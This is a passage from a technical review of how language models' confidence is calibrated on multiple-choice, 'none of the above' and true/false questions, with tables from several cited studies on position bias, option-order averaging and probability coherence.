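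This correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues note that, despite the paper's title, their goal was not to match confidence to accuracy. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that "N/A" is not always neutral. When the task is to decide whether one text follows from another, "N/A" seems to follow from "N/A", which biases the estimate towards yes.

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions (such as 5%), then divides it out of the model's answer probabilities on the rest. This would work perfectly if the prior were the same on every question. In Ok and colleagues' tests with at least three options, PriDe reduced the average accuracy spread from 16.7 to 9.6 points but hardly changed how many answers depended on the order. So either the prior varies between questions or the estimates were inaccurate.

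Counting how often a model chooses each letter doesn't show how many of its answers depend on the order of the options. Suppose two models each choose A 40% of the time when every option appears equally often under each of four letters. One might change its answer with the order on 80% of questions and choose A 44% of the time on those, while the other might change its answer on only 20% of questions but always choose A on them. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often answers change and how strongly the changing answers favour certain letters.

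### When the bias harms calibration

In the two-option example, the preference doesn't affect accuracy, because the better option has the higher probability in both orders. But if the model is right on 70% of such questions, it is overconfident by 0.08 when it answers A and underconfident by 0.09 when it answers B.

Ordinary ECE can miss these errors. An option with a content probability of 0.84 would also get a confidence of 0.78 if it appeared at B. A bin at 0.78 could mix A answers right 70% of the time with B answers right 84% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 77% would be right and the bin would look well calibrated. Good overall calibration, such as Kadavath and colleagues found, therefore doesn't rule out a letter preference.

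The preference reduces accuracy when it is strong enough to change the answer. With the same prior, the model rejects the better option if it is at B and has a content probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The model is then also overconfident in the wrong option. By contrast, a failure of symbol binding can reduce accuracy without harming calibration. A model that can't connect the options to their letters may give every letter the same probability. It is then perfectly calibrated but only as accurate as random guessing, even if it could have answered every question in its own words.

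A letter preference can improve calibration if it matches the answer key. If A is correct on 60% of questions, 0.78 and 0.61 are the right probabilities in the example, and removing the preference would make them worse. In practice, correct answers can be unevenly distributed across letters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing their own multiple-choice questions seldom made D the correct answer.

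### What averaging improves and what it costs

Khan and colleagues directly measured how averaging affects calibration, using 1,200 questions from four tests. They took a plain average of the letter probabilities over four option orders.

| Model and method | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, one order | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, four orders | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.032 |
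| Qwen3-1.7B, one order | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, four orders | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.084 |

Lower confidence accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in the smaller model and three-quarters in the larger one, and higher accuracy accounted for the rest. Averaging also slightly improved the ranking of answers, raising the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.80 in the larger one.

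Letter preference probably wasn't the main cause of the original overconfidence. The larger model was more overconfident even though it had the weaker preference, choosing its most common letter 29% of the time compared with 40% for the smaller model. A plain average lowers confidence whenever different orders give different answers, so it can offset overconfidence unrelated to letters. Averaging the log-odds removes the letter preference more precisely but would leave more of the other overconfidence.

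A plain average can also lower confidence too much. Averaging lowered the mean confidence of the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B from 0.68 to 0.39, while its accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.48. For the 3-bit version, averaging cut the ECE from 0.514 to 0.054, although accuracy was still near chance.

Rotating four options takes four passes through the model per question, and using every order takes 24. PriDe needs about 1.15 passes on average if it rotates the options on 5% of the questions. Two orders give much of the accuracy gain from four. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, using two orders raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger one, while using four raised it by 5.3 and 3.8.

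Ok and colleagues tested a two-pass method that combines each option order with its reverse. Reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C, so the method cancels a steady preference for earlier letters but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Compared with using one order, it reduced the number of questions whose answer changed by about a third, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which models gave the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points, so consistency across orders is not good evidence that an answer is correct.

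### More options

Adding options can reduce the average effect of a preference for a single letter. Suppose the content alone gives the best option a probability of 0.7, the others share the rest equally, and the model favours A by a factor of 1.5 over every other letter. The best option gets 0.78 when it is at A, however many options there are. But with ten options it is at A only a tenth of the time, and elsewhere its probability is about 0.69. Across all positions, its probability differs from 0.7 by an average of 0.085 with two options, 0.044 with four and 0.018 with ten. A preference for several letters would have a larger effect.

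The available measurements of bias with ten options cover which answers models choose, not their calibration. Ok and colleagues tested 20 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. When reordering the options changed a model's answer, the answer tended to move towards the letters favoured by that model's estimated prior, as on four-option tests. *CCD-Bench* (2025) asked 17 models to choose among ten responses associated with different cultures, with no correct answer, and found negligible position effects overall. That result combines all the models, so opposite preferences in different models could have cancelled out.

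Averaging also takes more passes as the number of options grows. Rotating ten options takes ten passes per question, and using every order would take more than 3.6 million. Estimating the prior on 5% of the questions would take only about 1.45 passes per question on average.

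## None of the above, and lists with no correct option or several

Letter probabilities measure relative confidence, which is how strongly a model prefers one listed option to the others. Absolute confidence is the chance that an option is correct, regardless of the other options. The two can be equal when exactly one listed option is correct, as on most tests, but they can differ greatly when the list has no correct option or several.

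### Relative and absolute confidence

Suppose that at most one option can be correct, and that a_i is the absolute confidence in option i. The relative confidence is then

$$r_i = \frac{a_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_j a_j$$

where s is the chance that the list contains the correct answer at all. Take the question about the first US president and remove George Washington from the options. A well-informed model might give Barack Obama a chance of 0.0003 and Michael Jackson 0.0001. Its relative confidence in Obama is then 0.0003/0.0004 = 0.75.

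An ordinary multiple-choice test can't detect this problem, because its writers guarantee that s is 1. A model that gives its answers a relative confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated on such a test, even if it can't tell when the correct answer is missing. If the correct option were then removed from a quarter of the lists and the model's confidence stayed at 0.9, its accuracy would fall to 0.675 and it would be overconfident by 0.225.

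If the list includes "none of the above", that option should get the remaining probability, 1 − s, which is 0.9996 in the example without Washington.

### The test from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of every question with "none of the above" to test if their base models could assess whether each answer was correct or only pick the best one. On MMLU, the new option was therefore correct whenever the original (D) had been. Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option (D) became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was strongly biased against the new option. Such a bias also makes the total probability of the other options too high. If (D) is correct on 25% of questions but gets an average probability of 0.05, the other three together get 0.20 too much.

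Solved examples in the prompt didn't remove the bias. Kadavath and colleagues were surprised that it persisted with five examples, and using 20 didn't help either. If the examples came from the altered test and (D) was correct a quarter of the time, "none of the above" would have been the correct answer in about five of the 20, and only about one prompt in 300 would have had no such example. So the models had probably seen that the option could be correct.

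Some of the loss may come from questions that the change spoiled. Kadavath and colleagues considered the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions, but Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, judged it suitable for an average of 73% of questions in science and mathematics subjects and only 50% in the social sciences. One unsuitable question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. Without the correct answer, "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice.

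### Twenty-eight models in 2025

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on the suitable questions, asking them to reason step by step before answering. In one version, "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, and in another it replaced a randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Model | Original accuracy | "None of the above" is correct | "None of the above" is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 85.2% |
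| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 53.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 48.7% | 82.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 76.0% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% | 67.4% |

Tam and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy when "none of the above" is correct as 30–50%, though it ranged from 16 percentage points for the weakest model to 60 for Claude 3 Haiku. When the option was wrong, accuracy fell by a much smaller average of 6 points. A model that ignored the option should have improved in that version, because it would have had one fewer wrong answer to consider. The fall suggests that models sometimes chose "none of the above" when it was wrong, although they chose it far more often when it was correct.

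The wording of the option also affects accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 32% of these questions correctly when the option read "None of the above", but only 13% when it read "Answer not found".

Students also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions.

The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a model can compute the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it isn't listed. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper gives the drop for business ethics as 48.1% in its abstract and 66.3% in its main text.

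Computing the answer first doesn't always help. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) found that models sometimes kept recalculating until their result matched a listed number, instead of choosing "none of the above" or "something else". This kind of failure appeared in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

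### What happens to confidence

When Tam and colleagues removed the correct answer from the options, GPT-4o mini's confidence, measured as the probability of the letter it chose, fell by an average of only about 0.03. The largest fall in any subject was 0.06, in international law, and in college mathematics the probability rose by 0.01.

The model's accuracy fell by about 0.40, so its overconfidence would have grown by about 0.37. The second figure is a rough estimate because Tam and colleagues measured accuracy after step-by-step reasoning, but measured confidence with a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. Still, the growth in overconfidence would be small only if the change barely affected the accuracy of immediate answers.

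### Why models avoid the option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", and some models then did worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from exams that this kind of option is seldom correct. GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy.

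Avoiding "none of the above" can be the right policy on ordinary exams. Suppose that it is correct on 10% of the questions that include it, and that a model sees a list of answers that is twice as likely to appear when none of them is correct as when one is. The odds that "none of the above" is correct are then 2 × 0.1/0.9, a probability of 0.18. A calibrated model would usually pick one of the other options, so it would usually be wrong on a test where "none of the above" is always correct. Such tests therefore exaggerate how badly a model would do on a mixed exam. Kadavath and colleagues' version is fairer because the option was correct only some of the time.

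Sánchez Salido and colleagues also see the drop as evidence that models recall memorized answers. But the average drop was still 50% on a set of university entrance questions that had never been public, so memorized test questions can't explain most of the drop.

Further training can make models choose "none of the above" more often, but it can also make them less accurate when that option is wrong. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization on questions that included the option. On MMLU, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. At these rates, the training raises overall accuracy only if the option is correct on more than about 24% of the questions that include it. On GPQA, the break-even point is about 30%. The training may therefore have increased how often the model chooses the option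 more than it improved the model's ability to tell when the option is correct.

### The least incorrect option

A different explanation is that models choose whichever option seems least wrong, without treating the others as false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly with the options in every order, which rules out lucky guesses and position effects as far as possible. They then asked about each option separately, and in another test replaced the correct option with "none of the above". These are the results for MMLU without solved examples:

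| Model | Accepted the correct option | Rejected a wrong option | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

On questions it had reliably answered correctly, GPT-4o accepted 27% of the wrong options. Each question had three wrong options, so it accepted an average of about 0.8 per question. It therefore accepted at least one on between 27% and 81% of these questions, depending on how the accepted options were distributed.

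The results of each test have another possible explanation. A model might accept wrong options because it tends to answer "yes", and it might avoid "none of the above" because that option is rarely correct in exams. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the correct option with meaningless text and telling the model that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the questions and GPT-4o mini on about 33%.

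A model may choose a wrong option partly because it was told to choose one. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options and an instruction to choose one. Models rejected both options more often when the researchers removed the instruction, so a model doesn't always treat the option it chooses as correct.

The other evidence is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that models' confidence in wrong options was 84% to 99% of their confidence in correct ones, but they counted only wrong options that the model had already accepted. They also took questions that models had answered incorrectly and replaced the chosen option with meaningless text. The models then chose the correct answer 31% to 58% of the time, but guessing among the three remaining options would succeed 33% of the time.

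Another test used questions that models had answered incorrectly and let them select every option they judged correct. They included the correct option 79% to 94% of the time. This is consistent with their having given it some weight originally, but a model that selected every option would score 100%. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B also included the correct option more often than the wrong one it had originally chosen (85% versus 70%), which doesn't fit a stable ranking of the options.

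Good evidence supports the hypothesis as a description of the older models' behavior, since they often picked the correct option without rejecting the others. There is less evidence that they internally represented several options as correct. A model that chooses the least incorrect option can also be well calibrated on ordinary tests, because calibration there requires only the right relative probabilities.

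### Decision models and several correct choices

Decision models, a type of system that appeared in 2026, report relative confidence directly. A decision model takes some information, an instruction and a list of choices. Instead of writing text, it returns a probability for each choice, and the probabilities sum to 1. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI.

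These models can be well calibrated when exactly one choice is correct. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found this for Jev's choice probabilities on 37 datasets, and *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.045 for a newer version. Jev also returns a number called "confidence". *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) explains that this number is 0 when the probability is evenly split and 1 when it is all on one choice, so it is also a measure of relative confidence.

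Munot used three datasets in which a list can have several correct choices. The correct choices in MetaTool are the software tools a request needs, those in HotpotQA are the passages that support an answer, and those in ECtHR are the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights violated in a case. For lists with one correct choice, the ECE was 0.08 to 0.14 on MetaTool and 0.01 to 0.03 on ECtHR.

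When two choices are correct, the models put most of the probability on one instead of giving each 0.5. One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Answering it requires both players' dates of birth, so the passages about them are both correct choices. Jev gave the passage about Rubin 0.93 and the one about Sharapova 0.07. Across the models and datasets, the average difference in probability between the highest and lowest correct choices was 0.55 to 0.74.

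A model can give a correct choice a low probability because another choice in the list is also correct, so a low probability doesn't mean that the model rates the choice as wrong. When Munot removed the correct choice with the highest probability from the MetaTool lists, Jev's average probability for the other correct choice rose from 0.11 to 0.71.

Some of the unevenness is unrelated to content. Munot also filled lists with five identical copies of a correct choice, each of which should get a probability of 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities was 0.17 to 0.26 for Jev and 0.37 to 0.79 for the other two models. Those two usually gave the highest probability to the first copy.

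This makes it hard to find all the correct choices by setting a minimum probability. TypeSafe's documentation uses a minimum of 0.25 in an example with three choices. On Munot's lists, which mostly had ten choices, the best minimums were between 0.02 and 0.08, and even these selected exactly the correct choices for only 34% to 64% of lists. Munot picked each minimum using the same lists, so results on new lists would probably be worse.

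### Lists with no correct choice

Munot also tested lists with no correct choice, made up of either the wrong choices from the original list or random ones from elsewhere in the dataset. For ECtHR, he used cases with no violation of any listed article. The models' mean confidence in their top choice was between 0.49 and 0.87. Because every choice was wrong, their accuracy was zero and they were overconfident by the same amount.

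Luna refused to answer 46% of the lists of random choices, so its mean confidence covers only the lists it answered. A refusal could be a sign that no choice fits. Munot resent one refused request with small changes, and Luna answered when the list included a suitable passage or "none of the above".

With "none of the above" on the list, the models often chose it:

| Choices on the list | Jev | d1 | Luna |
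|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, random | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| HotpotQA, random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, original wrong choices | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| ECtHR, original wrong choices | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the wrong choices match the question. A random passage usually has nothing to do with a HotpotQA question, so a model can reject it by topic alone. The original wrong passages are often about the same people or events as the question, so the model can reject them only by checking whether they support the answer.

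ECtHR is even harder, because an article can be clearly relevant to a case without having been violated. If the facts describe harsh prison conditions, the model might have to predict whether the court considered them harsh enough to be a violation. Only 153 of the 1,000 test cases have no violation. A model that couldn't distinguish these cases from the rest should give "none of the above" a probability of about 0.15 every time, and would usually choose an article instead. The low rates on ECtHR may therefore reflect the difficulty of the legal judgement more than a bias against the option.

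High rates are only impressive if models don't also choose "none of the above" when a correct choice is present. Munot partly checked this on MetaTool by adding a "None" option to lists with one correct tool. The models chose the correct tool 67% to 80% of the time, so they wrongly chose "None" on at most a third of the lists.

Models may also have information about their uncertainty that their choice probabilities leave out. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that Jev's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1 only because they omit a share for "I don't know". Recovering that share raised the median match between Jev's probabilities and the true ones from 0.771 to 0.978, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Forcing the listed probabilities to sum to 1 hides both this kind of uncertainty and the different case where a model knows that every choice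 is wrong.

### Whether the 2022 finding still holds

Some newer models avoid "none of the above" less strongly than those of 2022 did. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option in 68 medical questions, and a clinician checked that it was then the right answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before answering, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also found one of the smallest losses on MMLU in a version of DeepSeek-R1, from 72% to 60%, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 89% to 65%.

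The decision models' results suggest the same when the wrong choices are easy to reject. But none of these later studies repeats the 2022 test on a current base model, and Munot reports how often models chose "none of the above", not whether its probability was calibrated. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that every model is biased against the option. High confidence on lists with no correct choice remains a problem in the systems tested in October 2026.

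## True/false questions

A true/false question gives a model one answer to accept or reject, so it can measure absolute confidence, which letter probabilities on an ordinary multiple-choice test do not measure. Some questions are written in this form, such as those in BoolQ, one of the tests that Michael and colleagues used, and the true/false statements on many exams. Researchers make others from multiple-choice questions by taking one option and asking whether it is the correct answer.

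### Converted multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues turned to true/false questions after their base models did badly on questions that had "none of the above" as an option. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when judging a proposed answer. They made two items from each BIG-bench multiple-choice question, one with the correct option and one with a randomly chosen wrong option, so half were true.

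The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these items, except that answers it rated as almost certainly true or almost certainly false were wrong more often than its probabilities implied. The results on MMLU were similar. These results suggest that the model's trouble with "none of the above" came at least partly from the option itself, not only from an inability to recognise a wrong answer.

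### Judging the model's own answers

P(True) was less reliable when Kadavath and colleagues asked the models about the models' own sampled answers. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic and writing code. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, although correct answers still tended to get higher values than wrong ones. If P(True) is always about 0.5, it is too low by about 0.3 when 80% of the answers are right, and too high by the same amount when 20% are.

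Solved examples improved calibration much more than they improved AUROC, so they mainly corrected the size of the probabilities. Showing the model several of its sampled answers first also helped, and combining this with 20 solved examples gave the best Brier scores.

A sampled answer is hard to judge because the model already assigns it a high probability, whereas a random wrong option may be obviously wrong. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This doesn't require a model to recognise its own writing, and Kadavath and colleagues note that their models had no way to tell which text they had written. The two experiments also used different tasks, so the source of the answers may not fully explain the difference in results.

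### How the choice of items changes calibration

The share of true items can decide whether a model appears calibrated. Suppose that 80% of correct answers look right to a model, and so do 20% of wrong ones. It reports P(True) = 0.8 when an answer looks right and 0.2 when it looks wrong. Here is how it would do on two tests of 200 items:

| | 50% of items true | 25% of items true |
|---|---|---|
| Items rated 0.8 | 80 true, 20 false | 40 true, 30 false |
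| Share of these that are true | 80% | 57% |
| Items rated 0.2 | 20 true, 80 false | 10 true, 120 false |
| Share of these that are true | 20% | 8% |
| Mean P(True) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The first test could be built from one correct and one wrong option per question, and the second from all four options. The model is perfectly calibrated on the first test, but its mean P(True) on the second is 0.16 too high, even though it assigns P(True) to each answer in the same way.

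The usual ECE would not show this error. It is calculated from the model's confidence in its reply, which is always 0.8 here, because a P(True) of 0.2 means a confidence of 0.8 in "false". On the second test, the model answers 40 true items and 120 false ones correctly, or 80% of the total, so the ECE is 0. The "true" replies are overconfident, the "false" replies are underconfident, and the two errors cancel. Researchers should therefore plot P(True), rather than confidence in the reply, against the share of items that are true.

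A model has no information about the share of true items unless the prompt provides it. This may be one reason why solved examples improved P(True), though Kadavath and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their fixed prompt contained three correct and three wrong answers, while 20 examples drawn from the test itself would have shown roughly how often the sampled answers were right.

How plausible the wrong answers are also matters. If 50% of the wrong answers in the example looked right to the model, instead of 20%, only 62% of the items it rated 0.8 would be true on the balanced test. A model that is calibrated on random wrong options could therefore be badly overconfident on ones chosen to be plausible.

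Michael and colleagues tested harder wrong answers with HaluEval, a set in which about half of the answers are deliberate fabrications. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stated their confidence that each given answer was correct. They tended to be overconfident, which here means that they accepted answers too readily: their mean confidence was higher than the share of correct answers in the set, which was 52%. By this measure, a model that rated every answer at 0.1 would be underconfident, even if it was sure they were all wrong.

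### Whether the confidences fit together

If at most one of several answers can be correct, a model's confidences in them should sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if one of them must be correct. Its confidences in a statement and in the statement's negation should also sum to 1. Confidences that follow such rules are called coherent.

Suppose a model judges four options separately and rates them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. These ratings sum to 2, although only one option can be correct. Normalization divides each rating by the total, which gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. This keeps the order of the options within the question, but it can change how answers to different questions rank against each other. If another question's ratings sum to 1, an answer rated 0.7 on that question stays at 0.7, so it ranks below the first option before normalization (0.7 against 0.9) and above it afterwards (0.7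 against 0.45).

Normalization can also make a wrong answer look likely. If the correct answer is missing, as in the earlier example of the first US president without Washington on the list, a model can rightly give every option a low probability, but normalization then scales those probabilities up to sum to 1.

Incoherence can reveal miscalibration without an answer key. When exactly one of four options is correct, P(True) should average 0.25 over all the options. If the four values sum to 2 on every question, the average is 0.5, which is 0.25 too high whichever options are correct. But a model can be coherent and still miscalibrated, for example if it always gives 1 to one option and 0 to the others but picks the wrong option half the time.

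Philosophers disagree about whether these rules apply to language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) doubts that models can be required to have coherent degrees of belief, because it is unclear what a model's degrees of belief are. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) instead requires coherence of the method used to measure belief. If a method finds that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should also find that the model strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. The second argument is enough for practical purposes, because without coherence, a program that accepts every statement rated above 0.5 could accept both a statement and its negation.

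*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that four models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the decision model Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, in more detail. They used 160 items with three possible labels each, exactly one of which applied. In one set, a sentence could follow from a text, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked one question about whether it applied and another about whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. For Qwen, they measured both the probability of "yes" as the first token and the probability that the model stated.

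| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Mean confidence that a label applies (should be 0.33) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Mean confidence that it does not (should be 0.67) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities leaned towards "no" and its stated probabilities towards "yes", which means that much of the incoherence depends on how researchers measure confidence. Jev's errors were concentrated on uncertain answers. When its confidence that a label applied was between 0.3 and 0.7, the pair's sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.142, compared with 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token errors were large at every level of confidence.

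Some of these errors may come from wording rather than logic. When there are three labels, "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is either Y or Z", but Jev's probabilities for the two versions differed by an average of 0.060, about as large as its error on negation.

Li and colleagues also asked which of the three labels applied, and the resulting probabilities differed from the yes/no probabilities even after normalization. A label's probability differed between the two formats by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first token. After they rescaled the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1, the differences were 0.096 and 0.085. A threshold chosen for one format may therefore be wrong for the other.

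### Rescaling against rival answers

Open questions have no list of options to normalize over, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had the model generate its own alternative answers. They attribute overconfidence to a model's tendency to accept a claim merely because it appears in the prompt, especially when the model knows little about the topic. For example, a model might give 60% confidence that someone was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% that the same person was born in 1990.

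The method has the model answer a question, write several alternative answers, and rate each answer in a separate prompt. If c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and c_i the confidence in rival i, the rescaled confidence is

$$\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

The maximum leaves the confidence unchanged when the total is below 1, so a model that rejects every answer keeps its low confidence. The weights w_i come from a separate classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. The weights are low for rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. If the original answer is rated 0.9 and distinct rivals are rated 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the rescaled confidence is again 0.45.

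The full method, called DINCO, averages this result with agreement among sampled answers. The table shows ECEs on TriviaQA for the first four models and on SimpleQA for the last two:

| Model | P(True) | Rescaled P(True) | Agreement | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
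| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.089 |

Rescaling lowered the ECE of every model, but only slightly for Llama. It also raised the AUROC in all six cases, which would not happen if it just lowered confidence uniformly. The total therefore seems to contain information about errors. For Qwen3-8B, it was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. Averaging with agreement usually helped further, but it raised the ECE for Qwen3-1.7B.

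The gains were less consistent with numbers that the model wrote out. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.161 with a text-only version of DINCO, compared with 0.338 when it gave several guesses and their probabilities in one reply. But its AUROC was slightly lower (0.605 compared with 0.632).

Without the classifier's weights, which account for duplicate answers, the ECE of rescaled P(True) for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than with no rescaling. If a model rates both "George Washington" and "Washington" at 0.9, counting them as different answers halves the confidence in a correct answer. This problem should be smaller for multiple-choice questions because their options are usually distinct, but Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not test questions with fixed options.

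### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version of a question, the models chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, they answered yes or no to "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

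A consistent model would choose "valid" in the first version, "yes" in the second and "no" in the third equally often. These are the shares calculated from the English results:

| Model | First label, neutral question | "Yes" to the yes/no question | "No" to "Do you disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
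| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it implies. The second column fits this, but the third does not, because all five models said "no" to the last question less often than their neutral answers implied. More accurately, the models accepted the first label less often in both yes/no versions than in the neutral one. This may be partly because the neutral question always listed that label first, which could have led the models to choose it more often. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern. The experiment did not record the models' confidence in their answers.

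Other results also show that some models lean toward "true" and others toward "false". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* tested models on 300 grade-school mathematics problems, once with the correct answer proposed and once with a wrong one. Gemma 7B was right on 98% of the true items and 10% of the false ones, while GPT-3.5 was right on 76% of the true items and 97% of the false ones. If Gemma answered "true" to the other 90% of false items, its "true" replies were right only 52% of the time on a balanced test, so any high confidence in them would be badly miscalibrated. A test with only true items would not reveal this, because Gemma would get 98% of them right.

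Small changes in wording can have large effects on accuracy. When the researchers replaced "True or False" with "Yes or No", GPT-3.5's accuracy on the true mathematics items fell from 76% to 49%. The difference disappeared when they told the model to solve the problem first. Every proposed answer in this comparison was correct, so the fall may reflect a greater tendency to reject answers rather than a loss of ability.

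Changing a question into a statement can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. On a set of short deduction puzzles, GPT-3.5 accepted 16% of correct answers when prompted with "Is the answer …?" and 67% when given the answer as a statement to judge true or false. Its accuracy on wrong answers fell only from 93% to 87%, so its average over both kinds rose from 55% to 77%. The same change lowered GPT-4o's average from 82% to 78%.

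### Comparisons with multiple choice

Most recent comparisons between true/false and multiple-choice questions measure accuracy. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on practice questions for an exam about Scrum, a framework for organising software teams. The models averaged about 94.5% accuracy on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and 87.5% on true/false questions, even though true/false questions are easier to guess.

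This comparison used 32 questions of each kind, so the seven-point gap amounts to about two questions. The two sets also contained different questions, so the gap could reflect their difficulty. Still, the errors suggest why the format might matter. All three models accepted the statement that the Product Owner, who manages a team's list of planned work, is "the main person responsible" for engaging stakeholders. The answer key marks this false because the whole team is responsible. A multiple-choice version could draw attention to the distinction by listing the whole team as an option, whereas in the true/false version the model has to notice the word "main".

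The experiments on mathematics problems are better controlled because they used the same problems in both formats. Llama 3 8B was right on 67% of five-option questions and averaged 80% across true and false items. Ran and colleagues' correction for guessing would reduce these figures to 58% and 60%, removing almost all of the apparent advantage of true/false. The multiple-choice version also made "Something else" the correct answer on a fifth of the questions, which lowered the multiple-choice score.

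Neither comparison measured calibration, but Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence of overconfidence. When they asked Jev about each label separately, its average confidence in a label was 0.05 too high. In the choice format, the probabilities of the three labels always sum to 1, so their average can't be too high, but Jev can still favour the wrong label.

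## Model size and question difficulty

Early studies found that larger language models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Researchers have since found well-calibrated base models with fewer than a billion parameters, and large models that are badly overconfident on difficult questions.

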